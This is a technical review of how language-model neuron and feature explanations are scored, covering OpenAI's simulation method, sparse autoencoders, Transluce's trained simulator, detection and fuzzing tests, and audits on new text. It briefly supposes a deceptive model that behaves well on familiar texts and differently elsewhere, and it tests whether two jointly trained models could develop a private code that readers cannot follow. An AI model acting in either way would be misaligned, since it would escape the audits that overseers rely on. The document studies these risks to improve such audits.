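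A small example shows what a direction can do. Suppose one neuron fires equally on cats and cars, and another fires only on cars. In a text of ten tokens, with one token about a cat and one about a car, their activations are:

| Token | First neuron | Second neuron | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| each of the other eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same explanation, "cats", applied perfectly by the same simulator, scores 0.67 for the first neuron and 1 for the direction that subtracts the second neuron from the first.

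OpenAI's search starts from a random direction v and improves the explanation and the direction in turn. GPT-4 first explains the direction and simulates its activations in the usual way, which gives a prediction pₜ for each token. The search then holds these predictions fixed and adjusts v to increase the correlation between v · aₜ and pₜ. This correlation changes smoothly with the weights in v, so the program can calculate how to change each weight slightly to raise it. GPT-4 then explains the new direction, and the cycle repeats.

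In layer 10, this produced directions with an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The directions and neurons were explained and scored in the same way, so the neurons' low scores can't be due to GPT-4 being generally unable to write or apply explanations for that layer. This result supports the view that single neurons are often the wrong unit to explain.

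The comparison is uneven because the search optimized its directions to score well, while 0.147 is an average over unselected neurons. The search could also overfit, since it adjusts 6,400 weights and ten texts of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens. On a fixed set of that size, some direction would match almost any set of predictions perfectly. Generating a new explanation for each new direction makes overfitting less of a concern, because a direction that matched by accident would be unlikely to keep its meaning on new texts.

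Even a high score on new texts would not show that the model uses the direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues found apparent patterns in the top sentences of most random directions in BERT, so a direction can seem meaningful without being special. The search also doesn't require its directions to account for the rest of the layer's activity, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features must together approximately reconstruct the model's state. Nor can a search that maximises the simulation score correct errors that the score doesn't detect. For instance, it could find a direction that fits an overly broad explanation on the scoring texts and nowhere else.

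Direction finding therefore gives good evidence that layer 10 contains directions that are more explainable than its neurons, but the 0.718 score does not estimate how much of the layer GPT-4 can explain.

### Limitations that OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI acknowledged the method's weaknesses. The most basic is that a neuron may have no short explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* quotes a description of neurons that activate on "five or six different things with no discernible pattern". Other neurons might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have never named. Splitting such a neuron into cleaner features wouldn't help.

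The explanations also describe only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects on the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or might help it count sentences. The same explanation would get the same score in both cases. The method also does not explain how neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) work together to produce complex behaviour.

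An explanation with a high score could also fail badly on texts unlike those in the sample, because it describes a correlation between text and a neuron's activity, not the mechanism behind it. It could then "cause our understanding to generalize incorrectly", in words quoted by The Decoder. This matters for OpenAI's long-term aim of checking models for deception, because a deceptive model might behave well on familiar texts and differently on others.

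The procedure also takes a lot of compute and relies on a stronger model to explain a weaker one, which is a problem if the stronger model is untrustworthy. OpenAI hoped that smaller, trustworthy models could write the explanations, or that the attempt would at least teach researchers enough to design better audits. The first hope looks difficult to fulfill, since in OpenAI's results smaller explainers wrote worse explanations and larger subject models were harder to explain.

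## What the correlation can and cannot detect

A simulation score turns several hundred pairs of numbers into one, so very different sets of predictions can end up with the same score.

### Absolute strength

Rescaling or shifting all the predictions leaves the score unchanged, as with OpenAI's calibration step. Suppose a neuron fires on days of the week, and one simulator predicts 10 for each day and 0 for every other token. A second simulator predicts 1 for days and 0 for other tokens. A third predicts 6 for days and 5 for other tokens, as if the neuron were always active. All three get the same score. A high score therefore can't support "fires strongly on days of the week" over "fires weakly on days of the week".

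The correlation is sensitive to the relative strength of activations. Chen gives the example of a unit with activations of 0, 1 and 2 on three tokens. If the simulator predicts 0, 1 and 4, the order is right but the proportions are wrong, and the score is 0.96 instead of 1.

The correlation ignores the absolute level of a neuron's activation, which is mostly an advantage because explanations rarely mention it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages, depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

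### Within texts and between texts

Shifting all of the simulator's predictions by the same amount doesn't change the score, but raising them for one text and not the others does. A simulator can therefore get a good score even if it can't pick out the right tokens.

To see how, write aₛₜ for the true activation at token t of text s, āₛ for the average over that text and ā for the average over all tokens. The distance of an activation from the overall average then has two parts:

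aₛₜ − ā = (aₛₜ − āₛ) + (āₛ − ā).

The first part is how far the token stands out from its text, and the second is how far the text stands out from the rest. The predictions divide in the same way. Multiplying out the numerator of r gives four sums. Two of them combine a within-text part with a between-text part, and both are zero, because the deviations within any one text add up to zero. This leaves

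Σ(aₛₜ − ā)(pₛₜ − p̄) = Σ(aₛₜ − āₛ)(pₛₜ − p̄ₛ) + Σ(āₛ − ā)(p̄ₛ − p̄).

The sums of squares in the denominator split in the same way. Dividing through gives a formula that Chen adapts from older work in statistics:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r_w | correlation between the true and predicted deviations from each text's average, over all tokens |
| r_b | correlation between the true and predicted text averages, with longer texts counting for more |
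| η² | share of the variation in the true activations that lies between texts |
| η̂² | the same share for the predictions |

Take η = η̂ = 0.6, r_b = 1 and r_w = 0. The simulator gets the differences between texts exactly right, but its predictions within a text have nothing to do with the true activations. Its score is

r = 0 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36,

more than twice the average for GPT-2 XL. The explanation "cooking" might produce such a score for a neuron that fires on quantities in recipes, if the simulator spread its predictions over each recipe more or less at random.

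This simulator would score higher if its predictions were constant within each text. Then η̂ = 1, so the first term vanishes and r = r_b η. With r_b = 1, the score rises from 0.36 to 0.6. Predictions that are constant within each text can't score above η, and predicting each text's true average scores exactly η. If η̂ stayed at 0.6, the simulator would need an r_w above 0.375 to score higher than 0.6.

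How high the ceiling is depends on how a unit's activity is distributed. Suppose a top-and-random set has five texts of 64 tokens in which the unit fires equally strongly on k tokens, and five in which it is silent. Then η = √(k/(128 − k)):

| Active tokens in each top text | η |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 1.00 |

The ceiling is too low to matter much for a neuron that responds to a single word, but it can be higher than most published scores for one that responds to a topic. In the neurons that Chen sampled from OpenAI's release, η averaged about 0.29, also higher than GPT-4's average score.

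A large between-text part can be appropriate. If a unit is active throughout Korean text, its explanation only needs to identify Korean. But r alone doesn't show whether a simulator found the right texts or the right tokens within them, so Chen recommends also reporting the within-text part. Jev's average score of 0.33 on ordinary web text, for example, consisted of 0.285 from within texts and 0.045 from between them.

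### False positives too rare to sample

An error lowers the score only if it occurs somewhere in the scoring texts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, half of the predicted activations are false and the precision is 0.50. The top texts all contain "2000", so the explanation does well on them. The error will come to light only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random texts. If 0.1% of all texts contain "2001", the probability of this is

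1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. Otherwise, a perfect simulator gives the faulty explanation a perfect score. A tester would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of seeing "2001" even once.

This calculation leaves out the top texts, which may also mention 2001, since a text that names one year often names the next. The error is therefore probably somewhat easier to catch in practice, but even then it lowers the score only slightly. If the neuron fires once in each of the five top texts and "2001" appears once anywhere in the set, the score is still 0.91.

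The reason is that for a unit that is either on or off, and rarely on, the correlation is close to

r ≈ √(precision × recall),

with both ratios measured on the scoring texts. One false positive beside five true ones gives √(5/6 × 1) ≈ 0.91. The correlation thus does penalise false positives, but it can only count the ones in the sample.

The "stop" neuron is a real example. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI team, discovered it and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad, according to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues. In EleutherAI's version of the example, the unit fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that three of the five top texts contain "don't stop", the other two contain "won't stop", and the random texts contain no "stop" at all. Suppose also that in ordinary text "don't" accounts for 60% of the unit's activations, and that nine out of ten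 occurrences of "stop" follow some other word. If the simulator applies each explanation perfectly, the scores are roughly:

| Explanation | Top-and-random set | Very large random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.32 |

On the top-and-random set, the explanation "stop" scores the same as the correct explanation and higher than one whose predicted activations are all real. On the large sample, "stop" has the lowest score by a wide margin.

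EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall. A later OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), makes the same criticism and adds that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow. Larger autoencoders have sparser and more specific features, so random text is less likely to include an example that shows an explanation is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues show that the problem comes from the sampling rather than the correlation. They took neurons from vision and language models, each with a concept that described it well. To imitate an explanation that is too broad, they doubled the number of inputs labelled with the concept by adding the label to random inputs. The correlation fell, as it should, for 99.9% of the neurons when inputs were drawn uniformly at random, but for only 60% with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Using real broader concepts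 instead of random additions gave essentially the same results. Top-and-random sets did better with explanations that were too narrow, which the team imitated by removing half of the labels. The correlation then fell for 88% of the neurons.

They also tested neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Of 17 measures, ordinary correlation best separated correct explanations from incorrect ones. The top-and-random version of correlation did about as poorly as recall alone.

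### When rare errors matter

If an explanation only has to predict a unit's behaviour on ordinary text, a mistake about something that rarely occurs does little harm, so an error that takes thousands of texts to find may not seem worth finding.

This reply is fair for some errors. Suppose the explanation of the "2000" neuron also covered the Roman numeral MM. The false positives would be few compared with the neuron's real activations, so precision would stay close to 1. The mistake about "2001" is different because the neuron's real activations are as rare as the false positives. Precision depends on the number of false positives per true positive, and the number of false positives per text is a poor guide to that ratio.

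The same point holds for rare events in general, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) explains. Let q be the share of tokens on which the unit fires. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those tokens on which the explanation predicts an activation, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other tokens on which it wrongly does so. Then

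precision = q × TPR / (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR).

If the unit fires on one token in 10,000, and the explanation predicts every activation with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the explanation classifies 99.9% of tokens correctly. But its precision is only 0.09, because ten out of eleven predicted activations are false. If these errors are scattered randomly, five random texts totaling 320 tokens have about a 73% chance of containing none of them.

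The reply also fails for anyone interested in the texts where the errors are concentrated. In an article about the events of 2001, the explanation "year 2000 and 2001" would be wrong repeatedly. Bills and colleagues warn more generally that high-scoring explanations may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. If another neuron fires only on "2001", the same explanation could get a perfect score for both neurons, although they never fire on the same year.

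Whether an error matters also depends on what the model does with the activation. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* replaced features' true activations with ones predicted from explanations, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. This test doesn't penalize a false positive that has no effect on the output, and poor recall harms prediction more for a feature that fires often. Unlike the correlation, the test depends on the absolute strength of the predicted activations, so the paper first multiplied them by E[sa]/E[s²], where s is the predicted activation, a is the true one and E is the average over tokens.

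This would be a good way to find out how much harm broad explanations do, but the researchers considered GPT-4 simulations too expensive for measuring precision. They instead used explanations made of short token patterns with wildcards. These recovered more of GPT-2 small's performance than explaining pairs of adjacent tokens would, but they capture only very simple patterns. The researchers therefore haven't used this method to measure how much harm an English explanation like "stop" does.

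### Explanations as yes-or-no classifiers

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that an explanation of a sparse feature should serve as a yes-or-no classifier for whether a text activates the feature. Activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for each feature, so predicting whether the feature fires matters more than predicting how strongly. They think a predictor could capture most of the variation by giving the feature's average non-zero activation when it expects the feature to fire, and 0 otherwise.

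Whether it does depends on how much the non-zero activations vary. Let κ be their standard deviation divided by their mean. For a rare feature, a predictor of this kind that always correctly predicts whether the feature fires captures 1/(1 + κ²) of the variation, by the same algebra as one of Chen's formulas. This is 80% if the standard deviation is half the mean, 50% if the two are equal and 20% if it is twice the mean. The argument is therefore strong for features that fire at a fairly steady strength, and weak for features with a few very large activations and many small ones.

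Oikarinen and colleagues give some evidence against dropping activation strengths. On neurons with known functions, the correlation did better than the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which uses only yes-or-no values. They suggest that converting activations to yes or no discards useful information, and that no single threshold suits every neuron. But their test included neurons built to recognise a class of image, which may behave quite differently from sparse features.

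Nothing is lost if a feature can only be on or off. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) studies such features and scores their explanations with F1, adjusted for how often each feature fires. But one of these features was active on over half of all tokens, so the argument from sparsity wouldn't apply to it.

A yes-or-no test can also be too easy. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". The explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation, but only 0.19 on simulation. The marked tokens were either in links or clearly somewhere else, so recognising a link was enough for fuzzing. The simulator had to predict which parts of the link activate the feature, which the explanation doesn't specify.

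Paulo and colleagues also object that simulation scoring uses only activating texts. This isn't true of OpenAI's sets, in which half the texts are random, but the random texts contain so few near misses that the difference may be small. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests have a similar weakness. Random non-activating texts can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular context, so the explanation "stop" would pass a yes-or-no test with random texts as easily as it passes simulation scoring. To catch such mistakes, they suggest looking for difficult cases among the texts that activate similar features.

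## Sparse features, trained simulators and cheaper tests

Later in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied OpenAI's procedure to sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M. They used the score mainly to judge the autoencoder, by testing whether its features were easier to explain than neurons.

### The first scores for features

They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text. GPT-4 explained each feature from five of the 20 fragments that activated it most strongly, and GPT-3.5 simulated the feature on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. They skipped any feature that was active in fewer than 20 fragments, so the results leave out the rarest features.

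Unlike OpenAI's, the random fragments had to be ones in which the feature's activation varied, so the feature fires somewhere in all ten scoring texts. This makes it even harder to catch an explanation that is too broad. For example, if a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", a fragment about a bus stopping could be included only if it also contained "don't stop".

The first five features of layer 1, in the autoencoder's arbitrary order, came out as follows:

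| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The legal explanation reads much better than the one about the number 5, but it scores far lower.

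For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions from each of several other sources, including random directions, the raw coordinates of the model's state vector, and two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the states vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve. In the early layers, the autoencoder features scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they were barely ahead. The raw coordinates did no better than random directions.

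Every method scored much lower on random fragments alone, but the features still led, most clearly in the early layers. This comparison probably understates their advantage, because sparser units have fewer activations to predict in a set of only 640 tokens. This is decent evidence that autoencoder features are easier to explain than the alternatives in the early layers of one very small model, but the evidence is much weaker for later layers. The autoencoder method also had mixed success on the model's feed-forward layers, where many features never fired.

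### Sampling weaker activations

The Anthropic team that found the Arabic-script feature thought top-and-random sets were a poor test for sparse features. A sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so these sets mainly test whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero. The team instead divided the range from zero to each feature's highest activation into equal intervals and took examples from every interval.

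The team tested each feature on 60 snippets of nine tokens, or 540 predictions, and chose half of the snippets from these intervals. They reweighted the results to correct for the extra active snippets. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the explanations and simulated the activations. Features again scored clearly higher than neurons.

The team used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their spacing, so its figures are on a different scale from those of Cunningham and colleagues. In both studies, though, features ranked above the alternatives.

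### Transluce trains a simulator

Choi and colleagues at Transluce went back to neurons and tried to improve the explainer and the simulator. They explained all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating positive and negative activations separately. To choose the best of many candidate explanations for each neuron, they had to run the simulator many times, and a large prompted model was too slow for this.

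They therefore fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solely to simulate activations. It receives an explanation and a text, and outputs an activation from 0 to 10 for each token. It needs no worked examples or "unknown" placeholders, so its prompts are short.

Training a simulator properly requires accurate explanations, but finding accurate explanations requires a simulator. Transluce got around this in two stages:

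1. The first simulator learned from about 2,100 neurons, with each text paired with a randomly chosen candidate explanation. Many of these explanations were presumably bad.
2. The first simulator then scored the candidates for 2,000 new neurons, and a second simulator learned from the best candidate for each.

Transluce used the second simulator for scoring from then on. It also had GPT-4o-mini write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned the explainer to produce the highest-scoring ones directly. For the final database, the fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 explanations for each direction of each neuron, and Transluce kept the highest-scoring one. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

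### What choosing by score does to the score

The Llama neuron whose explanations scored anywhere from 0.01 to 0.86 shows how much selection can matter. Its strongest texts include a legal notice in capitals, a Russian sentence about data sets, an Italian one about black holes and a software bug report. GPT-4o-mini proposed five common elements:

| Candidate explanation, shortened | Simulation score |
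|---|---|
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |
| delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Picking one of these at random would give an average score of 0.25. The better of two random picks would average 0.45, and the best of all five scores 0.86. Most of that gain is real, since the fragments describe what the texts share. The highest-scoring explanation is a list of examples, which OpenAI's prompt discouraged. Part of the difference between the two projects may be that Transluce let its explainer write lists.

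Selection also raises scores by luck. If 25 explanations of a neuron were equally good but their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.04 above its true level on average. Choi and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the chosen explanations of 100 random neurons on texts not used in the selection. The scores fell by 0.04 on average, so luck with the texts explains only a little of the improvement.

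This check doesn't rule out another possible bias, because the same simulator scored both sets of texts. If an explanation scored best because it suited that particular simulator, it would keep its advantage on new texts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could teach a simulator links between explanations and activations that mean nothing to people. Scoring with a different simulator is a better test, and they did this in their comparison with human explanations.

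### The comparison with a human expert

Four experts tried explaining neurons, and the one with consistently higher scores, an author of the study, went on to explain 100 random neurons. This person saw the same texts as the explainer and could revise each explanation after seeing its score. They wrote about three explanations per neuron and spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. The highest-scoring human explanation then competed with the best of 25 automated ones on new texts:

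| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where automated won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automated explanations score higher with both simulators, so the result doesn't depend entirely on a simulator trained on similar explanations. But the pipeline had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had three. The comparison suggests that the pipeline beats a few minutes of expert work at a tiny fraction of the cost. Testing whether its explainer is better than the expert at explaining neurons would require giving both the same number of attempts.

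Changing the simulator affected scores much more than changing who wrote the explanations. The same automated explanations scored 0.23 lower with the other simulator than with the fine-tuned one, about four times the gap between human and automated explanations. The fine-tuned simulator may be better at applying explanations. It may also have learned what Llama neurons generally respond to, which would raise its scores even when the explanation didn't help.

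### Why 0.61 is not four times 0.15

OpenAI's average for GPT-2 XL was about 0.15, and it is tempting to read Transluce's 0.61 as a fourfold improvement. Almost everything about the measurement had changed, though:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Transluce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Choice of explanation | usually a single attempt | best of 25 |
| Simulator | prompted GPT-4 | Llama fine-tuned on neuron activations |
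| Scoring texts | 5 top, 5 random | 20 top, 5 random |
| Kind of text | web pages | web pages and chats |
| Neurons averaged | all 307,200 | 100 |

Without the fine-tuned simulator, but with the other changes kept, the average falls to 0.38. The scoring texts may also affect the average. Each Transluce text has at most 95 tokens, and the first 30 are always the same chat formatting, so a simulator trained on such texts could learn the usual activations on those tokens. Choi and colleagues emphasize comparisons with earlier work and baselines over absolute scores.

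Transluce's comparisons within its own setup are more informative than the two averages. With either simulator, marking the active tokens inside the text gave higher scores than OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because its candidates became less varied. Scores declined up to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas in GPT-2 XL they had fallen steadily through the layers.

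### Detection and fuzzing

Autoencoders can have millions of features, and simulating each one token by token takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI proposed two simpler tests in July 2024, which Paulo and colleagues developed further in their 2025 paper. In both tests, a model gives yes-or-no answers, so a smaller model can do the work, and a tester can use more texts from across a feature's range of activations.

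Their prompts use the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position" as an example. In detection, the model classifies each whole text as activating the feature or not. The correct answer is yes for a snippet about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are correct. Marking "tight end" in the Gronkowski snippet is correct. In another snippet, about offensive line coaches, the marks are on "about" and "men", so they are wrong even though the topic is football. EleutherAI made its incorrect examples by marking random tokens on which the feature does not activate, which may let a model spot some of them without using the explanation.

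A tester can score either test by balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy when the answer is yes and its accuracy when the answer is no. EleutherAI's first fuzzing sets had 50 correctly marked texts and 20 incorrectly marked ones for each feature. A model that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. A score of 0.5 on these tests is therefore roughly equivalent to a score of 0 for simulation, so a detection score of 0.75 is less impressive than a simulation score of 0.75.

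The two tests catch different mistakes. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B fires on verbs in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scoring model recognised the right verbs once they were marked, but the explanation was too vague about which sentences would activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason. (They also introduced intervention scoring, which judges an explanation by the effect of changing the feature.)

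In early fuzzing tests, EleutherAI found that its scoring model almost completely failed to recognise incorrectly marked texts, and suspected that the task was too hard. High accuracy on the correctly marked texts would then be weak evidence of precision.

### What the tests cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at the prices of the time:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
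|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Detection and fuzzing are five to six times cheaper than the efficient form of simulation and about 30 times cheaper than the slow form. EleutherAI's earlier figures implied a nearly 40-fold difference, but in that comparison the simulator had to write out every prediction in a structured format.

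In practice, the saving can still be much larger than fivefold. The same explanations got similar detection and fuzzing scores from Llama and Claude but higher simulation scores from Claude, so simulation seems to need the more expensive model. Claude's provider doesn't reveal the token probabilities that the all-at-once method requires, so the $31,500 in the table is hypothetical. A researcher without a strong local model would have to use the slow version.

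An even cheaper test, based on embeddings, turns the explanation and the texts into vectors and checks whether the activating texts lie closer to the explanation than the other texts do. It would cost about $50 for 100,000 features.

### How closely the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues applied all their tests to 800 explanations of Gemma features. They also asked people to rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale. One end of the scale meant that the explanation was unrelated to the text, and the other meant that it described the active tokens. The table gives Spearman correlations. Surprisal, in the last row, measures whether an explanation helps a language model predict the activating texts.

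| Test | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing agrees most closely with simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. Detection depends on finding the right texts and agrees with simulation only moderately, so the two could often rank a pair of explanations differently without either test being faulty. EleutherAI's earlier figure of 0.61 for agreement with simulation falls between the figures for detection and fuzzing because it averaged the two.

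The human ratings don't show which test is best. With only 81 explanations, the gap between 0.69 and 0.60 could easily be chance. Also, the top rating was for explanations that describe the active tokens, which suggests people mostly saw texts where the feature fired. Ratings of that kind don't measure precision well, as Oikarinen and colleagues proved for judgments of a unit's strongest inputs.

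The choice of texts given to the simulator also matters. Paulo and colleagues describe simulation scoring in one place as mixing top and random texts, and in another as traditionally using only activating ones. In practice, OpenAI and Transluce drew random texts whether or not the unit fired in them, whereas every text that Cunningham and colleagues used contained some activation. To compare the tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The 0.75 therefore shows that fuzzing agrees with simulation on a broad set of texts. Agreement with OpenAI's top-and-random scores could well differ.

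### Models trained to explain their own features

All these methods rely on an explainer that reads example texts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers that see no texts. Each feature has a direction, the vector it adds to the model's state when it is active. They inserted this vector into the explainer's input as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia. The subject model was Llama-3.1-8B, and one of the explainers was a copy of it.

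Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 new features with two scores. For the first, GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar the new explanation was to the Neuronpedia label, from 0 to 1. For the second, a simulator trained by Transluce's method predicted activations from the explanation. This score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations within each text, averaged over texts. Unlike the simulation score, it doesn't measure how well the explanation predicts which texts activate the feature more than others.

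| Source of the explanation | Similarity to label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on its own features | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on the same features | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with inputs aligned beforehand | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Neuronpedia's label | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The trained explainers do more than copy the label of a similar feature. On the second score, the three Llama explainers in the table do slightly better than the labels they learned from, presumably because training on many labels averages out some of the errors in individual labels. Qwen3-8B does slightly worse than the labels. One feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentions technical terms for computation, but the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. This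 improvement counts as a failure on the first score, which compares explanations with labels and doesn't use activations.

Failures of this kind are common. Li and colleagues examined 100 explanations that received a similarity score of 0. They attributed only about 27% of these scores to mistakes by the explainer and 43.5% to poor labels. The rest came from errors by the rating model or from features too rare to describe well.

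They also argue that a model has privileged access to its own workings and can therefore explain itself better than other models can. The results for features support this only weakly. Llama-3-8B, a different model, does just as well, and so does the 70-billion-parameter model on the second score once its inputs have been aligned. The advantage seems to come from similarity between the two models' internal states, which is also how Li and colleagues interpret the pattern. The practical benefit is clearer, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final similarity score and 80% of its final correlation with just 0.8% of the training data.

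### Natural language autoencoders

In explain-then-simulate scoring, an explanation describes a single unit's activity across many texts. The natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead describe the model's whole state at a single token.

It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives the state vector h and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

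FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average state and E is an average over many tokens. Always predicting the average state scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Like the simulator, the reconstructor turns text back into numbers, but its predictions can't be rescaled afterwards as they can with a correlation, so predicting the right pattern at the wrong strength lowers the score.

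The autoencoders for three Claude models reached reconstruction scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Before the main training, when the verbalizer had only learned to summarise the preceding text, the scores were 0.3 to 0.4. These scores can't be compared with simulation scores and are hard to compare even between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores of the three, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information known to be available to the model.

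Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code that reconstructs the state well but means nothing to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

An explanation can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false statements. The verbalizer regularly invents details, although Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes turning Claude's thoughts into text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that doesn't appear in the passage. Such false claims did not become rarer as reconstruction scores rose. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme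 rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

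## Testing explanations on new text

Simulation scoring uses texts chosen without looking at the explanation. Huang and colleagues instead treated each explanation as a claim about which words activate the neuron, then collected sentences that could show the claim to be false.

### An audit of the highest-scoring explanations

They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron activates on every word or phrase that fits the explanation, and on nothing else. They tested the two parts of this claim on separate sets of sentences.

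For the first half, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron didn't activate on the word or phrase, that was a false positive. For the second half, the team searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fit the explanation. If they didn't, the explanation had missed an activation. A phrase of several tokens counted as activating if any of its tokens activated the neuron.

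Huang and colleagues then checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it works with tokens instead of letters, so they used a simple program to do the checking for those explanations. They also threw out sentences where it was unclear whether the word fit.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 score of 0.56. When the team paired explanations with random neurons, F1 fell to 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contain real information about their neurons. But more than a third of the words that fit a top-scoring explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the activating examples did not fit the explanation. Within this group, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a more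 accurate explanation.

Some of the errors are hard to put down to bad luck:

| Explanation, shortened | Activates the neuron, as predicted | Should activate it but doesn't | Activates it unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| reflexive pronouns | people who blamed themselves | a woman who prepared herself for an interview | twisting a doorknob |
| colour-related words | a sky in violet and pink | a garden in shades of magenta | opening a bakery |
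| four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | revamping a website |

Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Most of the unexpected activations belonged to another coherent concept unrelated to the explanation, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

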